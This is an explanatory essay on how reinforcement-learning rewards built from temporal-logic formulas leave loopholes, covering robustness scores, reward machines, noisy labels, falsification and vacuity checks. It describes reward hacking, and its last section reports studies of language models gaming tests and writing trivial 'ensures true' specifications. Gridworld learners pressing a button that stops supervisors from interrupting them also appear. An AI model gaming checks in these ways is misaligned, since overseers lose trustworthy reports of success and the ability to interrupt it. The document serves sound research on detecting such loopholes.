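A positive score means the trace satisfies the formula, and a negative score means it doesn't. If x is 11 and then 5, the formula F(x < 10) scores the higher of −1 and 5, which is 5.

Each rule selects a single number, so a run's score depends on one signal at one moment. Suppose a robot must always stay out of a hazard and eventually reach a drop-off point, with both margins in metres. One robot keeps 1 metre clear of the hazard but stops 3 metres short of the drop-off, so it scores −3. Another drives 2 metres into the hazard and stops 2.5 metres short, so it scores −2.5. The second robot scores higher despite violating both requirements. It can return to the hazard repeatedly without lowering its score, provided it goes no deeper.

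The rules can also give a higher score for avoiding a trigger than for responding to it. The score of "if A then B" is the higher of B's score and the negative of A's score. Suppose the delivery robot registers a request within 2 metres of the order screen, and a delivery within 0.5 metres of the drop-off point. If it parks 20 metres from the screen, it scores 18 on G(request → F delivery). If it reads the screen and delivers, it scores at most 0.5. Under a sparse acceptance reward, the two behaviours would tie if deliveries carried no risk.

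Patrol formulas cause another problem, because on a finite trace GF north ∧ GF south depends only on the last step. If the checkpoints are 20 metres apart and each has a radius of 1 metre, a robot that patrols properly and finishes at one of them scores −19, while a robot that stops at the midpoint without visiting either scores −9.

This may help explain a result from Shah and colleagues, who trained learners on two kinds of robustness reward, including the one from Li and colleagues. The learners improved their robustness scores but made no accepting visits in either environment tested. The tasks required them to keep visiting several places in any order, and Shah and colleagues note that robustness scores often do not track acceptance on such tasks. CyclER instead measures progress only towards the next automaton transition.

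Even when the sign of the score is always correct, maximizing the average score can conflict with maximizing the probability of satisfaction. For example, a policy that succeeds by 5 on 60% of its runs and fails by 5 on the rest averages 1, while a policy that always succeeds by 0.1 averages only 0.1.

### Smoothed and summed scores

Some designers replace the minimum and maximum with smooth approximations, so that more than one moment affects the score. A common smooth minimum of the scores x₁, …, xₙ is

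−(1/β) log(e^(−βx₁) + … + e^(−βxₙ)),

where a larger β brings it closer to the true minimum. It can fall below the true minimum by as much as log(n)/β, which is 0.46 for 100 steps with β at 10. A robot that keeps a margin of 0.1 at every step satisfies its "always" rule but scores −0.36. A robot that violates the rule by 0.1 once and otherwise keeps a margin of 5 scores −0.10. The violating trace can score higher whenever the two worst margins differ by less than log(n)/β. Raising β narrows this range, but the score then depends almost entirely on the worst moment again.

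Any sum or average of margins lets a large margin at one step make up for a violation at another. Suppose a robot has a margin of 1 on nine steps and breaks the rule on the tenth, with a margin of −0.5. Its average is 0.85, which is higher than that of a robot that never breaks the rule but averages 0.1.

Adalat and Belardinelli give the learner the formula's current score, a number between 0 and 1, at every step. Their monitor keeps running minimums and maximums in registers, so the learner doesn't have to wait until the end of the episode for a reward. To prevent trade-offs with safety, they replace all later rewards with a fixed value of zero or less once the learner violates a safety rule.

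The monitor can still make finishing less rewarding than continuing. For F goal ("eventually reach the goal"), it stores the highest score so far, so a robot that once came close enough to score 0.9 keeps earning 0.9 at every step. If reaching the goal earns 1 and ends the episode, a robot that never finishes can earn a discounted total of up to 90 when γ is 0.99. This follows from the monitor's construction and isn't an observed result.

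They compared these quantitative monitors with Boolean ones, which reward only full satisfaction, and with each environment's hand-written reward. The table shows average task completion in four of the 12 environments.

| Environment | Hand-written reward | Boolean monitor | Quantitative monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | 99.1% | 4.8% | 94.8% |
| Mountain Car | 39.8% | 37.0% | 42.3% |
| Frozen Lake | 58.9% | 62.2% | 59.0% |
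| Conveyor Belt | 61.0% | 27.1% | 28.7% |

The quantitative monitor beat the Boolean one in every environment except Frozen Lake, though often narrowly. Adalat and Belardinelli note that in small grids, distance to the goal can mislead a learner because it ignores obstacles. The hand-written reward scored highest in nine environments.

These results mainly show that graded feedback helps learners make progress. Task completion is also a graded measure, averaged over all training episodes, so a learner can score well without satisfying the formula. In Cartpole, task completion is the average of how balanced the pole is and how close the cart is to its goal.

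### False labels

All these rewards depend on the labelling function, and a false label advances a reward machine just as a true one does. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* gives an example with coffee on 2 of 108 squares and a sensor that is right 99% of the time, whether or not coffee is there. Because coffee is rare, only about 65% of detections are correct. A single false detection moves the machine permanently to its "coffee" state, and the chance of at least one in 100 steps on empty squares is 63%.

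Whether the robot can exploit this depends on how it gets its reward. In that work, the robot always learns correctly whether it has completed the task, for example from a human supervisor. A false label can then mislead the robot but can't earn it any reward. *Noisy Symbolic Abstractions for Deep RL* (2022) describes a mining agent that mistakes another ore for gold, goes to the depot and fails the task.

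If the reward is computed from the labels, however, a false label earns as much as a true one. The coffee robot could wait in the office until its coffee sensor misfires. With γ at 0.99 and a false alarm on 1% of steps, the expected discounted reward for waiting is about half that of an immediate delivery, and higher than that of any real delivery that takes 70 steps or more. The robot would earn even more from a poster of a coffee cup that reliably triggers the sensor.

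One fix is to track a probability for each machine state instead of assuming that every label is correct. Prob-IRM, the method in *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments*, uses these probabilities to guide its reward shaping. It performed about as well as methods with hand-made machines, and better than recurrent neural networks, which have to learn what to remember. *Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments* (2024) reports that naive ways of handling uncertain labels have pitfalls, but that learners can still benefit from the structure of the task.

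Tracking probabilities works less well when the same error recurs. If the method treats each reading as independent, five detections in a row at the poster raise the probability of having coffee from 0.65 to 0.995. The designer can require a second kind of evidence, such as the weight of the cup, and check it again at delivery.

Errors in the event labels can also be deliberate. *Adversarial Attacks to Reward Machine-based Reinforcement Learning* (Nodari, 2023) proposes "blinding attacks", in which an attacker interferes with them to make a trained agent perform worse.

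### Learned labels and generated machines

Engineers can train a neural network to produce the labels. Li, Klassen and colleagues did this in *Ground-Compose-Reinforce*, using 350 recorded runs of a simulated robot arm that opens drawers and lifts boxes. They then trained the arm on rewards computed from the network's labels and tested it against the true ones. The arm learned to pick up three boxes in the required order every time, but averaged only 0.61 out of 1 on a task that involved finding and lifting a green box.

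Li and colleagues trained another network to predict the rewards directly, without a reward machine. The arm learned to get high predicted rewards but earned no true reward on any of the three tasks. This suggests that a reward machine with learned labels can be harder to exploit than a learned reward, at least when there is little training data. The comparison covers only one robot environment, and the researchers warn that ambiguous labels could still lead to reward hacking.

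Language models can also write the reward machines. *ARM-FM* (2025) turns a written task description and an image into a machine that rewards sub-goals such as collecting keys and opening doors. In *Ground-Compose-Reinforce*, OpenAI's o3 model wrote machines for four grid tasks without any examples from the environment. The reward hacking that paper reports came from the network that predicted rewards, not from a machine written by o3, so it doesn't show how often generated machines contain loopholes.

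A generated machine can contain the same kind of loop as the coffee machine. If opening a door earns a reward and closing it returns the machine to its previous state, the learner can earn the reward repeatedly by opening and closing the door. An engineer can rule this out before training by checking that no cycle in the machine includes a positive reward. The check doesn't cover the labels, so a robot might still earn the reward for opening a door by pushing it slightly ajar.

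## Searching for loopholes and reading the results

Checking for profitable cycles requires only the reward machine, but most other loopholes also depend on the environment, so the engineer has to search for them in that environment. The engineer can train many learners and see what they do, compute the best behaviour exactly, search for runs that break the formula, or look directly for policies that satisfy it vacuously.

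### Checking the formula before searching

Some faults can be seen in the formula alone. In *Formal Requirement Elicitation and Debugging for Testing and Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems*, Dokhanchi, Hoxha and Fainekos (2016) asked people who knew temporal logic to formalize the requirement that a car's speed go above 100 within the first 30 seconds and then stay above 100 for 20 seconds. One participant wrote F≤30(fast → G≤20 fast), where "fast" means a speed above 100.

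Every possible drive satisfies this formula. If the car is at or below 100 at any moment in the first 30 seconds, the "if" part is false at that moment, so the implication holds there, and F requires it to hold at only one moment. If the car is above 100 for the whole 30 seconds, the implication holds at time 0 because the car stays above 100 for the next 20 seconds.

Dokhanchi and colleagues' tool checks specifications for three problems: formulas that are always true or always false, requirements that repeat another requirement, and parts that make no difference. They ran it on 87 specifications from a study with 30 users of a graphical editor. Five failed the first check, nine the second and five the third. Most checks were quick, but one specification took 11 hours. The delivery rule G(request → F delivery) would pass all three checks, even though the parked robot would satisfy it.

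### Training many learners

Engineers can search for loopholes by training a learner, which requires only a simulator and the reward, both of which they already have. Any loophole the learner finds is real, at least in the simulator, but finding none does not guarantee that none exist.

How much an empty result means depends on the number of runs. If each independent run takes a loophole with probability p, the chance that n runs all miss it is (1 − p)ⁿ. When half of all runs take the loophole, five runs miss it with probability 0.5⁵, or about 3%. Rarer loopholes need many more runs:

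| Share of runs that take the loophole | Chance that five runs all miss it | Runs needed for a 95% chance of seeing it |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3% | 5 |
| 20% | 33% | 14 |
| 10% | 59% | 29 |
| 1% | 95% | 299 |

Five clean runs can't even rule out, at the usual 95% level, a loophole that 45% of runs would take.

These figures assume that the runs differ only by chance. But fifty runs of one algorithm share a reward and an exploration schedule, so they can all miss the same loophole. In FrozenLake, 44 of 50 learners avoided the trigger under sparse acceptance, but only about half did so with shaping. An engineer limited to ten runs may learn more from five under each of two rewards than from ten under one.

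Each run also has to end, so a long delay usually looks the same as an endless one during training. The exception is a deterministic environment with a fixed policy that depends only on the product state. In that case, if a product state repeats with no accepting visit in between, the robot will repeat the same loop forever.

### Computing the answer exactly

If the engineer knows the transition probabilities and the product is small enough, a model checker can do the search instead. It computes the highest satisfaction probability that any policy can reach, and it can also evaluate a learned policy. Because it analyzes the loops a policy can end up in, it can distinguish a long delay from an endless one even when the environment is random. Hahn and colleagues used such a checker to confirm the satisfaction probabilities that their learner computed for 21 models with 3 to 122 states each.

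With exact values, an engineer can tell whether a disappointing policy comes from a loophole, a translation gap or a failure to learn. A return below the maximum means the learner failed to learn, as on the "deferred" model, where it misjudged a near-tie.

Synthesis tools also search exhaustively, but each returns only one of the strategies that satisfy the formula. A tool may therefore return a harmless strategy, unlike the blocking ones in Majumdar and colleagues' mazes, even when the formula has loopholes. The engineer also needs the well-separation test to find assumptions that the robot can make false.

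An exact result holds only for the model, so if the real cart driver behaves differently from the simulated one, the proof doesn't apply to the warehouse.

### Falsification

Falsification searches for a run that violates the formula. The engineer keeps the system under test unchanged, which may be a trained policy, and varies the starting state and external inputs. The search tries to push the robustness score below zero. It needs a simulator but no transition probabilities, so it works on large systems with continuous states.

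Arjomandbigdeli, Zhou and Bak (2026), in *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems*, explain the method with a simulated car that must not exceed a speed of 120 in its first 20 seconds. Each test sets the throttle at seven times and the brake at three. Full throttle at the first three times and none afterwards gives a top speed of 119.6 in those 20 seconds, a margin of 0.4. Full throttle throughout gives 120.2, which breaks the rule.

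In one system, a language model reads the signal names and the results so far, then chooses the next test. It needed fewer simulations on average than existing tools on 14 of 21 benchmark specifications. On six, it usually found a violation with its first test. A purely numerical search could do that only by luck, because it has no information before its first result.

Any violation that a falsifier finds is real, but failing to find one is only weak evidence that none exists. *Privacy-Preserving Robust Monitoring of Dense-Time Temporal Logic* (2026) selects formulas that simulated annealing, a common random search, had falsified in 55% to 90% of 1,000 runs. For these formulas, a single run would therefore miss an existing violation 10% to 45% of the time.

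A more basic limitation of falsification is that it searches for runs that violate the formula, so it misses specification loopholes, which satisfy it. To find the parked robot, the engineer has to write a second formula closer to the intended behaviour, such as F delivery with a deadline, and search for runs that satisfy the first formula but violate the second. The second formula needn't describe the whole task, but it has to rule out the loophole.

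The deadline is necessary because no finite run violates an unbounded "eventually". Falsification also can't reveal a translation gap, because finding one requires comparing the satisfaction probabilities of different policies. A test covers only one run, so it can't show that one robot left another with no way to reach its goals.

### Getting the search to reach the trigger

Conditional rules are also hard for falsifiers. The robustness score of "if A then B" is the higher of the scores for "not A" and "B", so it gives the search no information about B while A is far from happening.

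In a 2016 study, Dokhanchi and colleagues counted how often a simulated drive left a rule untested because its trigger never occurred. They ran S-TaLiRo, a standard falsification tool, on a simulated automatic transmission with four conditional requirements. For three of them, the trigger never occurred in 1,989, 1,994 and 1,996 of 2,000 drives, so the first was tested only 11 times. For the fourth, it never occurred in 97 of 307 drives. The formula with 1,996 untriggered drives also resembles the one that every drive satisfies, because it puts an "if" directly under an "eventually". Any car that starts slowly enough satisfies it at once.

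The usual remedy is to search in two stages, first for a run in which the trigger occurs and then for a failure to respond. Dokhanchi, Yaghoubi and colleagues (2017), in *ARCH-COMP17 Category Report*, compared this vacuity-aware search with ordinary search on a model of an engine's air and fuel control. After an abrupt throttle change, the controller had one second to bring the air-fuel error within a narrow band. They ran each search 50 times, with 100 tests each time.

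| Search method | Ordinary search | Vacuity-aware search |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform random sampling | 7 of 50 runs found a violation | 9 of 50 |
| Simulated annealing | 9 of 50 | 29 of 50 |

Five runs of ordinary annealing would all miss the violation about 37% of the time, while five vacuity-aware runs would all miss it about 1% of the time. The reason for this large improvement is unclear. When the researchers restricted the inputs so that every test set off the trigger, annealing succeeded in only 4 of 50 runs, and they concluded that the response was the hard part of this problem. Their two-stage search may have helped by trying to set off the trigger in the first half of the run, though they doubted that the extra time mattered here.

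Müller, Finkeldei and colleagues (2025), in *Falsification-driven reinforcement learning for maritime motion planning*, applied a two-stage search to trained ship controllers. Under the traffic rules at sea, a vessel that meets another in certain positions must make a clear turn within a time limit and then remove the risk of collision. The search steers the other vessel, which has to follow its own rules. It first minimizes how far the situation is from such an encounter and, once one arises, minimizes the margin by which the controller complies.

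Their results show how much better vacuous runs can make a policy look. They trained controllers with ten random seeds per method, penalizing every violation, and tested them on 10,000 random scenarios.

| Measure on random scenarios | Ordinary training | Training with falsification |
|---|---|---|
| Runs that comply, including those without an encounter | 95.7% | 96.3% to 96.6% |
| Runs with an encounter | 21.0% | 33.1% to 37.6% |
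| Runs that comply, among those with an encounter | 78.3% | 89.2% to 90.0% |
| Runs that reach the destination | 75.1% | 44.3% to 46.7% |

Among runs that tested the rule, the ordinary controllers broke it about twice as often as the retrained ones, although the two kinds of training look almost equally good in the first row. Falsification exposed this problem and retraining reduced it, but the retrained controllers also reached their destination far less often.

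On scenarios from the falsifier, the ordinary controllers complied 57.6% of the time overall and 35.9% of the time when an encounter arose. The other controllers complied in 72% to 73% of encounters, but they had an advantage because the scenarios came from the pool used in their training.

### Searching for vacuity directly

Bacchiani already searches over satisfying policies to find the environmental floor, but that search is for the lowest vacuity score. In FrozenLake the floor was 0, so the map didn't force the learners to avoid the trigger.

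An engineer looking for loopholes wants the highest score instead, which an ordinary model checker can find. In FrozenLake, the engineer sets "reset" to false, as in the replacement test, and computes the highest probability of satisfying the harder formula. This probability is 1, because the path that avoids the act square always satisfies the formula. The same calculation on the delivery rule would find the parked robot without any training.

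The calculation is exact, but it needs the full model. It shows only that a loophole exists, and a learner may not exploit it. Bacchiani's tasks all have a fixed length and no discounting, so his version can't detect endless delay or a translation gap caused by discounting. His version also checks only one part of the formula at a time. Someone still has to decide whether a vacuous policy is bad.

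### What each search has found

In the table below, "proved" means a proof or exact calculation shows that the loophole is possible. "Found repeatedly" means it appeared across many runs or environments, and "found sometimes" means the evidence is an isolated case. "Untested" means no result is known.

| Pattern | Training learners | Proof, synthesis or model checking | Falsification | Optimizing vacuity |
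|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid the trigger | Found repeatedly: 44 of 50 learners in FrozenLake (Bacchiani) | Proved for FrozenLake (Bacchiani) | Found repeatedly, as untriggered runs that hide violations (Müller and colleagues) | Proved to be a choice in FrozenLake (Bacchiani) |
| Make the assumption false | Untested | Found repeatedly: five of five mazes (Majumdar and colleagues) | Untested | Untested |
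| Put the goal off | Untested | Proved in a one-state example (Hahn and colleagues) | Untested; can't show endless delay | Untested; can't show endless delay |
| Profit from the cut | Found sometimes, with a numerical reward (Pardo and colleagues) | Proved for patrol formulas (Artale and colleagues) | Untested | Untested |
| Earn more while satisfying the formula less often | Untested; "deferred" was an estimation error (Hahn and colleagues) | Proved (Hahn and colleagues; Alur and colleagues) | Untested; single runs can't show it | Untested |
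| Collect shaping reward without finishing | Found sometimes, with a risk score (*Reinforcement Learning for Safety Testing*) | Proved for the coffee robot's loop, by adding up its reward | Untested | Untested |

More than half of the cells are untested. There are results from exact methods for every pattern, but they come mostly from examples built to display the loophole, so they don't show how often ordinary formulas have one. Avoiding the trigger is the only pattern that many trained learners have shown on a temporal-logic objective.

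No known study has run all six patterns through the same search at equal budgets. Bacchiani's comes closest, with three reward schemes and nine environments, but it mainly concerns vacuity. Its budgets also differ, because each learner stops once it reaches the known optimum and some learners got far more episodes than others. Researchers do compare falsification tools at equal budgets, but they measure how quickly the tools find violations. The table therefore can't show which pattern is easiest to find or which search is best overall.

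All of the searches rely on the labelling function, so none of them tests whether the labels are correct. If a poster makes the coffee sensor report a cup, even an exact proof about the label "coffee" applies to the poster as well as to real coffee.

### When a search finds nothing

Two grids from a published benchmark for safe reinforcement learning show how an empty result can mislead. The first is a 9 × 9 map where the learner must visit coloured squares in order without hitting walls. Bacchiani audited a rule that the learner must move off a bomb after touching it for too long. The second is a 15 × 9 map with a moving enemy, and the audited rule requires the learner to get away after coming close to the enemy.

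| Grid | Task reward only | Sparse acceptance | Acceptance with shaping |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 × 9 with bombs | 0 of 28 learners found a satisfying policy | 0 of 28 | 28 of 28 |
| 15 × 9 with an enemy | 0 of 11 | 0 of 11 | 11 of 11 |

Shaping succeeded within 3,000 episodes. Extending sparse acceptance to as many as 2 million didn't help.

None of the 28 sparse-acceptance learners on the first grid satisfied the formula, so an engineer who trained only those learners would have found no vacuous satisfaction. Finding no loopholes in 28 runs would normally rule out any loophole that more than about 10% of runs take, but that calculation applies only to learners that satisfied the formula. An engineer should therefore report the number of successful learners next to the number of loopholes. If only a tenth of runs learn the task and half of those take a loophole, five runs have a 77% chance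 of missing the loophole.

More training sometimes solves the problem. In Whisky-and-Gold, a small grid where drinking whisky makes the learner's later moves unreliable, only 27 of 50 learners trained with the task reward always satisfied the formula, but a larger training budget fixed this.

A satisfaction probability can also be hard to interpret without knowing the maximum achievable. In two other environments from DeepMind's AI Safety Gridworlds, the set of small test environments that includes Whisky-and-Gold, all 50 sparse-acceptance learners satisfied the formula with probability 0.5, but this was the maximum in only one of them. In Absent Supervisor, the learner must reach a goal without doing anything punishable while its supervisor is away, and all 50 shaped learners reached a probability of 1. In Safe Interruptibility, the learner must reach a goal without pressing a button that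 stops its supervisor from interrupting it, and no policy can do better than 0.5. When trained there with the task reward alone, 47 of 50 learners pressed the button.

### When a weakened formula seems to change the policy

An engineer may also want to know whether a rule influenced training at all. Bacchiani proved that it can be meaningless to test this by weakening the rule, retraining and comparing the policies.

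Suppose every trace that satisfies the original formula also satisfies the weakened one, and some policy satisfies the original with certainty. That policy then satisfies both formulas with certainty, so it earns the highest possible sparse acceptance reward under either. The same holds for the shaped reward, because its expected return is c + kP, where P is the probability of satisfying the formula, c is the same for every policy, and k is positive. Maximizing this return is therefore the same as maximizing P.

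In FrozenLake, replacing "reset" with true removes the reset rule, but both eight-move paths are optimal before and after the change. If learners trained on the original formula mostly avoid the act square and those trained on the changed one mostly cross it, the difference may only reflect how they chose between equally good paths. Similar behavior in the two groups wouldn't show that the rule had no influence.

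The results would still be informative if learners trained on the weakened formula often stepped on the act square and never reset. That policy earns nothing under the original formula, so a tie couldn't explain the difference.

To see how often such experiments have problems, Bacchiani audited 173 published specifications. Of these, 149 came from DeepLTL, a project that trains learners on LTL tasks, and 24 were reward-machine tasks. They contained 4,526 places where a tester could weaken a part of the formula. In 3,482 of them, weakening one part gave the same result as weakening another, so a tester couldn't tell which one caused a change. Another check flagged 1,297 parts that must be true for the whole formula to be true. Some parts had more than one problem, and only 631 of the 4,526 (14%) passed every check.

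The audit shows that an engineer often can't learn what a rule does by deleting it, but it involved no training and didn't count loopholes. The theorem may apply even to the 631 that passed, because it concerns optimal policies rather than the form of the formula.

Bacchiani also ran a control to check that training influence is detectable when the experiment is sound. One objective required a visit to the act square and the other forbade it, so no policy could be perfect for both. He trained 50 learners on each objective, and all of them learned it. He compared how often the two groups visited each state, using a statistic that is near zero when two sets of samples look alike. The statistic was 0.618, and differences between random seeds alone would rarely push it above 0.026.

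The two objectives demanded opposite behaviour, so the control shows that the test can detect a large effect but not whether it can detect a subtle one.

### Language models trained on formal checks

Language models also learn from strict automatic checks, such as whether a program passes its tests. In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) tested models in eight settings, none of which used temporal logic. In two of them, the model had to write code for a set of tests, one of which expected a wrong answer. Code that passed every test, including the one with the wrong answer, counted as specification gaming.

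They compared four pairs of openly available models, before and after reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks. The training raised the average rate of gaming by 32% to 170%. Some of the earlier models had trouble getting far enough in the harder settings to game them, so, as in the Shield grids, a weak learner can make a specification look safer than it is.

In *SpecRL*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained language models to write specifications for existing programs. The programs are in Dafny, a language with a built-in verifier that checks whether a program meets its specification. Every program meets the specification "ensures true", so a model rewarded only for passing the verifier could write that every time.

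Huang and colleagues measured how much a specification rules out by running each program, changing its outputs to wrong ones and checking how many of these the specification rejected. For a program that returns the largest number in a list, a specification might require only that the result be at least as large as every element, so it would accept 100 for [3, 1, 4, 1, 5]. A model could earn up to 0.2 for code that compiles, 0.3 for passing the verifier and 0.5 for the share of wrong outputs that its specification rejected.

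Under this scheme, "ensures true" would still earn 0.5, while a serious attempt that compiled but failed verification would earn 0.2. Huang and colleagues therefore gave no reward to trivial specifications, or to answers that changed the program or added assumptions for the verifier to accept without proof. They introduced these penalties as a precaution and don't report how often models wrote trivial specifications without them.

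They did measure the effect of removing other parts of the reward when training a small model. With the complete reward, the model rejected 22.2% of wrong outputs. This fell to 19.1% without the tests on wrong outputs and rose to 29.4% without the reward for passing the verifier. In the latter case, however, the model had learned to write demanding specifications that the verifier couldn't prove, and it passed verification less often than the 1.7% it managed before reinforcement learning.

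A designer could apply the test on wrong outputs to a temporal formula by writing a few traces that the formula should reject. For the delivery robot, these might include a shift spent parked out of sight of the screen, a shift spent blocking the aisle, and one parcel delivered for three requests. A program can check each trace in moments, without a learner or a model of the environment. If the trace of the blocked aisle is finite, the designer has to choose how to treat its end. The method also catches only the loopholes that someone has thought of.
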